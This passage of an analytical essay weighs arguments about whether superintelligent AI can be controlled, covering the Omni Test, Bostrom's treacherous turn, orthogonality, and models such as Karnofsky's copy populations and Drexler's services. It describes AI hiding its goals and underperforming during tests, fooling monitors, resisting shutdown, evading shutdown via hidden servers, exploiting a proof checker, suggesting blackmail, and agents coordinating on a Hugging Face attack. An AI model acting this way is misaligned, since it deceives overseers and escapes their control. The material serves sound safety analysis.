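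Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to do so with a related argument. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation before deliberating. If a simple program could predict whether an AI would do harm, the AI could run it on itself and learn the result early, so they conclude that no such program can exist. The assumption seems too strong, because chess players know before thinking that they will choose a legal move. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that they can't prove the assumption and that their argument doesn't rule out predictions that are merely very probable. For those they appeal to the *good regulator theorem*, as Yampolskiy does. But the version of the theorem that Yampolskiy quotes is about a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple", which must mirror the system it controls. This again concerns perfect control, and people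 routinely control things with rough models of them.

Yampolskiy also argues that people could never fully explain or understand a superintelligence, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and so can't fully represent a mind with many more. That is plausible, but full understanding is rarely necessary. Engineers have verified an operating system without any of them keeping the whole system in mind at once.

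The rest of the case mixes theorems with opinions. Yampolskiy surveys thirteen fields, from control theory to astronomy, mostly by quoting other people, and admits to being "forced to cherry-pick quotes". Some of the quotations report theorems, such as Arrow's, which shows that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few reasonable conditions. This makes it harder to say what humanity as a whole wants from an AI, but it doesn't prevent anyone from switching the AI off. Other quotations are assertions, such as an engineer's remark that anything that can fail will fail. Yampolskiy notes that the people quoted as saying control is impossible offer no proofs either.

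Rice's theorem is the most relevant of these results, and Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's answer to it. We would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived from outer space, Russell says, but we get to design ours. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory and then estimates how likely it is to help. A leading AI conference had about 10,000 attendees, of whom perhaps 100 went to a workshop on safety. If those 100 were each ten times as productive as the others, the chance that the first AGI would come from them is

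(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900) ≈ 9%.

Yampolskiy's 91% chance of having to deal with an "arbitrary" AI is a rough guess about who will build AGI, based on who attends workshops. It doesn't make Rice's theorem apply, because a program built by careless developers is still one particular program. A better reason to worry is that developers train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, so even careful developers may not know what their program will do.

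Yampolskiy's paper also quotes an earlier warning from Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist about AI, that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, "some of whom are nice". Yampolskiy replies that the burden of proof lies with those who think control is possible. That may be a sensible rule for deciding whether to build something, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't prove that it's impossible.

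### Which premises need extreme capability?

The theorems about checkers don't depend on superintelligence, and neither does the argument about an order to disobey. The argument from unpredictability requires a system that makes better decisions than people, which chess programs already do at chess. An AI that searches for a checker's mistakes has to be good at finding them, but how good depends on the checker and on how many attempts the AI gets.

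Two of Yampolskiy's other premises require far more of the agent. One is that safety must be perfect. Missing one harmful plan in a million is fatal only if a single plan can defeat every other defence and leave nobody able to recover, so this premise assumes an agent powerful enough to win at the first opportunity. Without that assumption, the impossibility of a perfect checker is a reason to have several layers of defence, as in aviation.

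The other assumption is that "whoever is more intelligent will be in control". Yampolskiy supports this mainly by saying there seems to be no evidence of a less intelligent agent keeping control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. Nothing in computation theory implies the assumption. Davis, Grace, and Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this same assumption that intelligence brings power.

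## Is it sound to reason from an agent with unlimited or unknowable powers?

Someone designing an AI can ask what it would do with unlimited powers, to find faults in the design, without expecting anyone to build an AI that has them. An engineer can likewise ask whether a bridge would survive a thousand lorries without predicting that a thousand will ever cross it at once. Such a thought experiment is different from arguing that people will lose to a real AI because its powers will be unlimited or unknowable.

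### The Omni Test

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Omnipotence test for AI safety* turns the assumption of unlimited powers into a design standard. The Omni Test asks developers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the AI would then do something terrible, Yudkowsky argues, they have written a program that would hurt people if it could, and they should treat this as a bug even if the AI will never have such powers.

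An agent's choice normally depends on its goals, its beliefs and the actions open to it. An agent that could choose any outcome with certainty would pick the one it valued most. The test therefore removes every limit on knowledge and power, so that the choice depends only on the agent's goals and any rules about when to stop.

Suppose a hospital tells an AI to minimise complaints from patients. If the AI has ordinary powers, its best plan may be to shorten the queues, but with unlimited powers it could reduce complaints to zero by making sure there were no patients. The ordinary AI has the same goal, and behaves well only because it can't carry out the second plan.

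An AI could pass the test by noticing that something strange had happened and suspending itself, so it doesn't need to use unlimited power wisely. The test applies only to agents meant to act in the wider world, so a program that considers only chess moves doesn't have to pass it.

Yudkowsky compares a failed test to a fault in a spacecraft. In his example, NASA's engineers find that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and blow up a rocket's engines. They would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because whatever went wrong in the rare case might go wrong in others.

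The test favours having an AI detect sudden gains in its own ability and wait for approval over having programmers watch for those gains, ready to press a pause button. The second safeguard works only if the gains are slow enough for the programmers to react.

It also favours lists of approved plans over lists of forbidden ones. Suppose an AI can think of 1,000 plans, of which 50 are harmful. Programmers could forbid the 50 or approve the other 950, and either rule would work equally well. Now suppose the AI becomes able to think of a million new plans, 5% of them harmful. The list of forbidden plans lets through 50,000 harmful ones, while the list of approved plans lets through none. But the AI also can't use the 950,000 harmless new plans until somebody approves them.

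Yudkowsky wants two lines of defence. For the first, designers assume every lock and firewall will fail, and build an AI that would do no harm anyway. For the second, they assume the first has failed, and add measures, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, to stop an AI with realistic powers. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, which sets out the more general rule behind the test, compares these measures to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but they plan to run the reactor without a meltdown.

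Only the second line of defence requires an estimate of what the AI could do. The test is not an estimate of that, so someone who expected superintelligence to be fairly weak could still use it, and it isn't evidence that an AI would be all-powerful. Yudkowsky's reason for the test is that nobody can be very confident of an upper limit on an advanced agent's power, so safety shouldn't depend on one.

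### When to assume the worst

The Omni Test is an extreme case of the common habit in AI safety of assuming that whatever can go wrong will. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for making this assumption and argues that people often confuse them.

One reason is that an opponent looks for your mistakes. If a hostile AI searches for a harmful plan that its ten human reviewers will miss, it doesn't help that such plans are rare.

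Unlike an adversary, a training process isn't designed to cause harm, so the risk depends on how common dangerous results are. If half the AIs it might produce were safe, people would have about a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Quintin Pope argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that a system in training has fewer adversaries than a computer network does, and that people manage without a security mindset in most fields, including raising children.

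Other reasons don't require anyone to believe the worst case. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is usually false, because a code that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Someone might also guard against many unlikely accidents because they add up. A hundred independent accidents with a 0.1% chance each have a combined chance of

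1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 10%

that at least one will happen.

Shlegeris credits a colleague, Mary Phuong, with a simpler distinction between asking when to believe that things will go badly and asking when to concentrate on the cases where they do. The Omni Test is a precaution that addresses only the second question, so it is not a basis for predicting that things will go badly.

Even if an AI is hostile, the worst case doesn't have to involve extreme powers. Shlegeris gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to the scenario where an AI becomes superintelligent during training and uses unknown physics to escape from a disconnected computer. Such an AI could probably just wait, since its developers would want to connect it to the internet to make money.

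### Can a real system meet the standard?

NASA's engineers can fix their code, but nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI pass the Omni Test. For example, an AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. If programmers make it want to have an off switch, it still won't want anyone to press it. If they make it want to be off whenever its operators want it off, it has a reason to influence what they want. If they make it want to shut down once somebody presses the switch, it may first build another machine to fetch the coffee. Arbital calls putting the principle into practice a "major open problem".

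In the comments on the Omni Test article, a reader called Paul asks about an AI made of many interacting parts. One part might propose plans while another looks for problems in them. If only the first part became omniscient, it could get any plan past the second. Paul says it is "pretty ambitious" to demand safety even in this case, and he doesn't expect such a large gap between the parts to open unnoticed. He also thinks designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap would be safe.

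The reply is that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead of the others, then limit that part or suspend itself. This is sensible engineering, but somebody still has to set the threshold, and the detector has to work even if the part it monitors tries to evade it. An omniscient planner would presumably know how to fool the detector. The reply therefore depends on detecting the gap early, while the planner's powers are still limited.

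*Robustness to Scale*, a 2018 essay by Scott Garrabrant, offers a less absolute version of the standard, under which a proposal should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, as the AI becomes more capable. Garrabrant worries about any proposal that doesn't, but admits that this is very difficult to achieve. He says developers may have to depend on less robust systems and "be careful not to push them too far".

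Garrabrant also describes a type of failure that the Omni Test would miss. An AI might predict whether people would approve of an action before taking it. With perfect predictions, it would do only what people approved of, so it might pass the test. A weaker version makes mistakes, which can multiply when it combines many predictions. If each prediction is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a hundred in a row are all right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Developers therefore have to test a system at its actual level of ability. One reader's review of *Robustness to Scale* adds that this kind of failure is less worrying if the relevant part is verifiably well above the level it needs.

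Used alone, the Omni Test would also reject safeguards that work against limited agents. Suppose one barrier stops 95% of escape attempts by an AI about as capable as a good human hacker, and another stops none. Neither would stop an agent that could choose any outcome, so both would fail the test. Yudkowsky avoids this problem by keeping barriers as a second line of defence. But the first line is still an open problem. Until it is solved, barriers are a large part of the protection developers have, and comparing them requires an estimate of the AI's real powers. Some safety research therefore assumes systems only moderately more capable than people.

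### Predicting the result without the moves

Those estimates may still be possible even though people can't foresee what a more intelligent agent will do. If that inability ruled them out, it would also rule out predicting that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains how someone can predict an outcome without knowing any of the moves that will lead to it.

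Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell Garry Kasparov's play from that of an ordinary grandmaster. He would predict the same next move for either player, the best one he could find, but he would still expect Kasparov to win. Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants to get there and knows the way.

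Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, develops the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. Now imagine a second program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but your expectations about the game are completely different. If a win required ten particular moves in a row, with 20 to choose from each time, RandomBlue would find them with a probability of

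(1/20)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1 in 10 trillion.

Deep Blue looks for winning moves, so a surprising move from it suggests that you are in more trouble than you thought, while one from RandomBlue, which plays at random, suggests that you will soon win.

The argument is a reply to critics who refuse to believe in a danger until somebody describes the exact plan. It also contradicts the idea that a superintelligence would be unknowable, because the forecast depends on knowing what the stronger player wants and how well it plays. Arbital explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds more intelligent than their own.

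But the forecast is only as good as that knowledge. In a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, one reader compares Kasparov to a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows how such predictions fail. Suppose the heater produces 2,000 watts and the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The heater can then keep the room at most

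2,000 / 100 = 20 degrees

warmer than the outside air. If it is −5°C outside, the room won't get above 15°C, and a cleverer thermostat wouldn't change this. A prediction that an agent will reach its goal has to include an estimate of its means and of what it is up against.

Skill in one setting is also weak evidence of skill in another. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a novice can't imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't knock the board over. Even within a game, a player that is stronger on average may still have weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that superhuman game-playing systems were highly vulnerable to opponents designed to exploit their flaws. A superintelligence might have fewer such flaws, or might find and repair them, but its opponents would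 have a reason to look for them.

### An agent that hides its aims

The airport prediction also depends on knowing where the driver wants to go. A driver who meant to kidnap you might follow the right route most of the way. Bostrom thinks an AI with harmful goals could similarly behave well while it is weak, and act on those goals only when people can no longer stop it. He calls this the *treacherous turn*.

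Bostrom uses the idea to argue against a natural proposal for making AI safe, which is to keep a new system in a confined environment, test it many times, and release it only if it behaves well. A harmful AI that understood the test would behave well to get out. It might also fail difficult tasks on purpose to appear harmless. If its programmers secretly watched its internal workings, it might notice and disguise its thinking. It might even encourage them to shut it down, if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

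Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares this kind of reasoning to a debate in the philosophy of religion. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose. Many philosophers conclude that it probably has none, and that God therefore probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to draw this conclusion, because God could have reasons beyond our understanding.

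Sceptical theists argue that suffering can seem pointless without this being evidence that it is. According to Danaher, Bostrom similarly argues that a superintelligent AI can seem friendly without this being evidence that it is. Both arguments assume a mind so far above ours that we can't infer its purposes from what we see.

Danaher examines the consequences of accepting such a defence. Critics say that sceptical theists could never know whether to help anyone. If they found an injured child tied to a tree in the woods, the child's suffering might, for all they knew, serve some greater good. Danaher thinks that accepting the treacherous turn would have narrower consequences, because it concerns only AI, but that they would still be serious. People would have to view every AI with deep suspicion. If an AI could hide its intelligence, a dangerous one might already exist, and Danaher suggests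 that Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson could be waiting to act. People also could not trust the benefits that AI brought them, because these might be part of a long deception.

Danaher sees two possible responses to these consequences. One is to treat them as absurd and give up or revise the idea that leads to them. Nobody worries that the sun won't rise tomorrow just because past sunrises can't logically guarantee another, and perhaps we should treat an AI's good record in the same way. The other is to accept the consequences, which would mean that Bostrom isn't worried enough and that people should shut down all AI research and hope no existing system has already passed the threshold. Danaher doesn't choose between them, and asks the participants in the debate to settle how likely a scenario must be before it should be taken seriously.

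By Bayes's rule, each test that an AI passes multiplies the odds that it is safe by P(passes | safe) / P(passes | harmful). If safe and harmful AIs are both certain to pass, this fraction is 1 and passing is no evidence of safety. If a safe AI always passes but a harmful one sometimes fails, each pass raises the odds. The table shows the odds after 1,000 passed tests, assuming even starting odds, a safe AI that always passes, and independent tests.

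| Chance that a harmful AI gives itself away in each test | Odds that the AI is safe |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 23,000 to 1 |
| 0.1% | About 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.0001% | About 1.001 to 1 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 |

The problems Danaher describes apply in full only to the bottom rows, where concealment is perfect or nearly so. A harmful AI that gave itself away once in a hundred tests would be easy to tell from a safe one. The weak point in the calculation is that it assumes the tests are independent. If a harmful AI gave itself away only in situations nobody had thought to test, it would pass the thousandth test as easily as the first. Varied tests, and tests that the AI can't distinguish from real use, therefore provide much better evidence than repeated ones.

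The claim that an AI could hide its goals perfectly also assumes extreme ability, much like the claim that it could neutralise every attempt to stop it. The AI would have to start hiding before anyone noticed that it had something to hide. Bostrom allows that there might be a brief moment before it realises it needs to deceive people, though he thinks it could quickly hide the evidence. Less capable systems might give warning by trying to deceive people and doing it badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not keep their goal secret for long. But cases like this can't show how many other systems have hidden goals, since people can count only those they discover.

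We can judge whether a system has plans from how it works as well as from how it behaves. We know how a pocket calculator works, so we know it isn't plotting against us. Similarly, the engineers who built Watson to answer quiz questions had good reason to think it had no long-term plans, whatever it said. This kind of evidence is weaker for large neural networks, because even their developers don't fully understand how they work, but we still have some.

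The comparison with the sunrise isn't quite fair to Bostrom either, because the sun has no motive to deceive anyone. A bank doesn't assume that an employee is honest merely because no money went missing while the auditors were in the building, and it can take this precaution without doubting everything else it knows. Danaher notes that Bostrom expects an AI to be able to carry out a longer and more deceptive plan than a person could. That is a difference of degree, and how much suspicion it justifies depends on its size.

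If an AI could hide its goals perfectly, its good behaviour would not be evidence for or against treachery. Someone who treated bad behaviour as proof of danger and good behaviour as proof of concealment would be making a claim that no evidence could count against. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares. Answering it requires reasons to expect harmful goals that don't depend on how the AI behaves.

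### Two meanings of intelligence

The usual reason is the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument uses this thesis illegitimately. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
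2. An agent could combine any level of intelligence with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival.

They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater, and in the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. This change of meaning makes the argument invalid.

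Using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't help, they argue. If both are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for moral reasons, so a mind that far exceeded ours should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go, but it threatens nobody because it only chooses among moves on the board.

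To become dangerous, a Go program would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of these thoughts couldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to allow the first kind of thought but not the second.

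Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but being able to consider an idea doesn't mean accepting it. If "bad" meant "leads to fewer wins", the program would correctly answer that killing everyone wasn't bad. If "bad" referred to human suffering, the program might agree that killing everyone was bad and still not care.

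Häggström also explains why such an agent would rarely change its final goal. An AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips might consider protecting ecosystems instead, but its only standard for deciding would be the number of paperclips. Switching goals would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't switch. It might switch under threat, however. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the first AI adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the first AI and every paperclip it finds if it refuses. The first AI would accept, but only because doing so would result in more paperclips.

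Müller and Cannon's own illustration supports this reply. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps reconsidering what the problem is. Their general may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general takes a much wider view than the soldier but still pursues a fixed goal, which is to win the war. An AI could take an equally wide view of how to win at Go without questioning whether it should try to win.

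Häggström concedes that the reply assumes stable final goals are possible. They might not be if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that there is an objective morality, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and that any agent that discovered it would act on it. If the first claim had a 50% chance of being true, and each of the others had a 50% chance given those before it, the chance of all three being true would be 12.5%. This would lower the risk without removing it, and might not even lower it that much, because an objective morality could favour replacing us. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that humanity's extinction would be ethically best, although it might not involve harming anyone.

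Greater intelligence might also make an agent less moral. Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that learns so much that it concludes morality is an illusion. Adapting the three traditional attributes of God, Barta considers an AI that is as powerful, knowledgeable and good as is physically possible. Designs that maximise one of these qualities usually sacrifice some of another, so Barta doubts that any AI could have all three at their maximum. This is plausible, but a somewhat less capable AI would meet people's needs if it were reliably safe.

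Häggström's defence works best for an agent with one clear final goal. He doubts that people have such goals, and an AI trained on human writing might not have one either. The orthogonality thesis can't settle whether it would, because the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. How likely a hostile AI is depends on what training produces. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often defend the weak claim about what is possible and then argue as if they had shown that hostile AI was likely.

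The debate about goals also doesn't establish how much power an AI would have. Müller and Cannon don't challenge the premise that a superintelligence would be out of human control, and Häggström offers no new evidence for it. A Go program might work out that a bribe would help it win, but that wouldn't give it the ability to rob a bank for the money.

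## Which other descriptions have been proposed, and what do they imply for control?

A threat model built around one all-powerful agent assumes a single system that is vastly more intelligent than people, acts in the world, has its own goals, and takes power by force or deception. At least seven other descriptions of advanced AI drop one or more of these assumptions. Some make control look much easier, while in others the same catastrophe happens in a different way.

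### A population of human-level systems

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drops the assumption of superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained the first copy could then run a huge number of copies. Suppose training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and each copy uses 10<sup>14</sup> per second, or about 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> per year. The same amount of computing would then run

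10<sup>30</sup> / (3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>) ≈ 310 million copies

for a year.

Karnofsky, working from a report by Ajeya Cotra, likewise estimates that there could be several hundred million copies of the AI. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky compares them to a fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

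Present hardware would support far fewer copies, about 316,000 for a model like Kimi K3 on the earlier estimate, but each copy can work on many tasks at once. At a guess of 100 tasks per copy, that makes about 32 million workers, spread across every company that owns chips. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI population could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn 32 million workers into 800 million in one year.

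Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they would first look for a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run without anyone shutting them down. They might persuade people to rent servers for them, or make it look as if a company's computers were busy with the company's own work. Karnofsky also doubts that a balance of power between many companies' AIs would protect us, because the AIs might side with one another.

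The danger depends heavily on whether the AI systems would coordinate against humanity. Karnofsky openly assumes that they would, and leaves the reasons to other essays. If only a tenth of 300 million copies were hostile, those 30 million would face the other 270 million as well as the human population. Such a population is in some ways easier to control than a superintelligence, because human experts could understand its members' plans. Millions of conspirators would also have to communicate, and any of them could reveal the plot. But copies of one model share its flaws, so whatever turned one copy against people might turn the others too.

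Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a more capable population. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects both the idea that such a country would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He applies the economic concept of marginal returns to intelligence, which adds little to a project that is waiting for an experiment, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He still expects large returns in biology, where about one major discovery a year drives perhaps half of all progress, and where many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes.

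Amodei lists laws and people's reluctance to change their habits as one of the limits on AI, but these would slow down only an AI that respected them. A hostile AI could ignore them whenever it expected to get away with it, so the dangers of AI might not arrive gradually even if the benefits do.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million AI geniuses appeared around 2027. The country might be hostile. Terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or company might use it to seize power. Even if it only traded peacefully, it might cause mass unemployment, and the rapid changes it brought might destabilise society in other ways. Of these dangers, only a hostile country requires AI that disobeys people. Making the AI perfectly obedient would remove that danger, but it would also give terrorists and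 dictators a more reliable tool. Amodei believes the odds of overcoming these dangers are good if people act decisively.

Amodei's figures for the geniuses' speed are inconsistent. His definition gives them 10 to 100 times human speed, but in the thought experiment they are "hundreds of times faster" and yet take only ten actions for each of ours. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the machines as building things "autonomously and perpetually", whereas Amodei describes tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The word "country" may exaggerate what the AI would start with, since real countries have land, factories and armies. Amodei replies that the geniuses could take control of existing robots or design new ones, and that people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met.

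### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) drops the assumption that superhuman ability has to belong to an agent. Companies develop AI to perform tasks, so Drexler expects a growing collection of services that would eventually cover nearly every task, including developing new services. One of his examples is a translation service, which could be far better than any human translator and have extensive knowledge of the world without having any goal beyond translating the text it is given.

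To develop a drug, a company might use one service to propose molecules, another to predict which are toxic and a third to plan the laboratory tests, with people choosing at each stage. Together the services would do the work of a superintelligent drug designer, but none of them would have plans for the world. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* sums up the idea as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." An intelligence explosion wouldn't need an agent either, because services that automate AI research could speed up the whole field.

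This arrangement gives people many places to intervene. They can restrict the information and resources that each service receives, and they can have competing services check one another. Drexler argues that collusion between the services would be fragile. Suppose a harmful plan needs the cooperation of five services, and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

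1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83%.

If the five are copies of one model and always react the same way, the chance is only 30%. The checks therefore work best between services that differ in design and training.

Drexler also expects people to keep making the big decisions, because competition gives them little reason to hand those over. An army may have to let software guide its missiles, since fractions of a second matter, but a government considering a war usually has time to compare advice from several systems.

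Drexler doesn't claim that such a world would be safe. Services could help criminals, and companies could use them to make addictive products. They could also make it easier to build a dangerous agent, and the proposal depends heavily on people having little reason to build one. Drexler says general-purpose agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide. But someone who wants to make money with as little supervision as possible has a good reason to prefer one system that does the whole job, and AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks in many fields. Drexler presents the services model partly as a description of how AI is developing and partly as a recommendation, and so far it has held up less well as a description.

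### Collectives that are cleverer than their members

Even if no single AI were much more intelligent than a person, a large group of them might be superintelligent together. Genewein and colleagues treat this as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. Unlike Karnofsky's scenario, this route doesn't require the members to share a hostile goal. They might form a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, whose beliefs and aims differ from those of its members. For example, thousands of AI agents at a bank might each make only sensible loans, but if they all lend to the same booming industry, the bank takes a reckless risk that none of them chose.

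AI groups could also organise themselves in ways that people can't. A human chief executive would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to spend half an hour with each of 10,000 employees. An AI chief executive could run 10,000 copies of itself and meet them all in half an hour, though it would still have to combine what the copies had heard. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI organisations might therefore need fewer layers of management. Alternatively, the agents might coordinate through prices and auctions, in a market too complex for any of them to understand.

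Collectives are hard to control because tests of individual agents don't show how a group will behave. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and that about 700 joined the attack. Genewein and colleagues think such incidents are probably not one-off bugs. When agents with plenty of computing power can't reach a goal in the usual way, they try other ways, including some that the designers of an automated test didn't anticipate.

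Agents can also police one another. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. But some agents spontaneously became whistleblowers. They criticised the cheats, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. In a real organisation, whistleblowers would also have to resist persuasion by the agents they reported.

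It is unclear how much a group gains from its size. A thousand people can search a forest much faster than one person, but in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups of AGIs would be superhuman at most research or only at a fairly narrow range of tasks. They also don't know whether copies of a single model would gain the benefits that human groups get from members with different skills.

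### Systems that explain but do not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. It would be highly intelligent but have no goals of its own and no means of acting on the world. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data. Another would use these theories to answer questions, with probabilities to express its uncertainty. Such a system might conclude that a chemical probably causes cancer, but it wouldn't campaign against it.

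Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Somebody has to set the limit. If it is one in a million, and an agent takes a million actions a day that all fall just below it, nearly one action a day will cause serious harm on average.

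Genewein and colleagues point out that a system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. If developers train it to make accurate predictions, they may unintentionally reward it for making the world more predictable. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing. If the system publishes a forecast of 10%, customers stay calm, and its expected Brier score is

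0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09.

If it publishes a forecast of 99%, customers panic, the bank is certain to fail, and the score is

(0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001.

Lower scores are better, so this training would reward the system for causing the failure. Developers can avoid this particular problem by scoring the system only on past events, or on forecasts that nobody has read.

It is harder to stop other people from turning the system into an agent. They could ask it which action would be most likely to make them rich, have a simple program carry out the answer, and then ask again. Genewein and colleagues expect strong economic pressure to do this, because human oversight is slow and expensive. Scientist AI could therefore be safe in itself and still not prevent a catastrophe. If it were used as a guardrail, people could still have agents, but everyone who builds a dangerous one would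 have to install it.

### Superintelligence for a limited purpose

Microsoft proposes to limit superhuman AI to particular problems, such as diagnosing disease and developing clean energy, and to build systems that always serve people. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, rejected the aim of building an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. The proposal does not assume that the most capable AI has to be general.

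A system that was superhuman only at medicine wouldn't count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition or Google DeepMind's, and it would be much easier to control than one that did. Doctors could test it on cases they already knew the answers to, and its developers could deny it access to money and to the computers that would train its successor. Its mistakes might kill patients, but they would be unlikely to affect systems outside medicine, such as the power grid.

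But useful purposes are often broad. Suleyman's examples also include an AI companion for everyone, which would have to deal with almost any subject. Narrow abilities can be dangerous too. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The program had no abilities outside chemistry, so restricting it to chemistry would have made no difference. A company that accepts limits may also lose customers to one that doesn't, so limits may not last unless governments apply them to everyone.

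### Systems with no drives of their own

Heylighen also argues that AI has no motive for a takeover. Living things must constantly rebuild themselves (*autopoiesis*) or die, so natural selection has given them a drive to survive and compete for resources. A language model doesn't maintain itself. If a data centre loses power, for example, the staff restore it. Developers and users also select models for usefulness, which tends to produce submissive systems rather than dominant ones.

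If this is right, people need not worry that an AI will resist shutdown, and control mainly means preventing misuse and harmful methods. In one of Heylighen's examples, a user who is about to be fired asks an AI for help, and the AI might look for incriminating information about the user's boss and suggest blackmail. Chatbots have also encouraged some users' delusions, because their training rewards them for pleasing people. Heylighen expects better training and guardrails to reduce such problems, though not to guarantee good behaviour.

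Almost any goal, even fetching coffee, gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct. Heylighen replies that language models choose steps that seem plausible given what people have written, and that no ordinary text would make turning people into paperclips seem plausible, except possibly the commentary on Bostrom's paperclip example.

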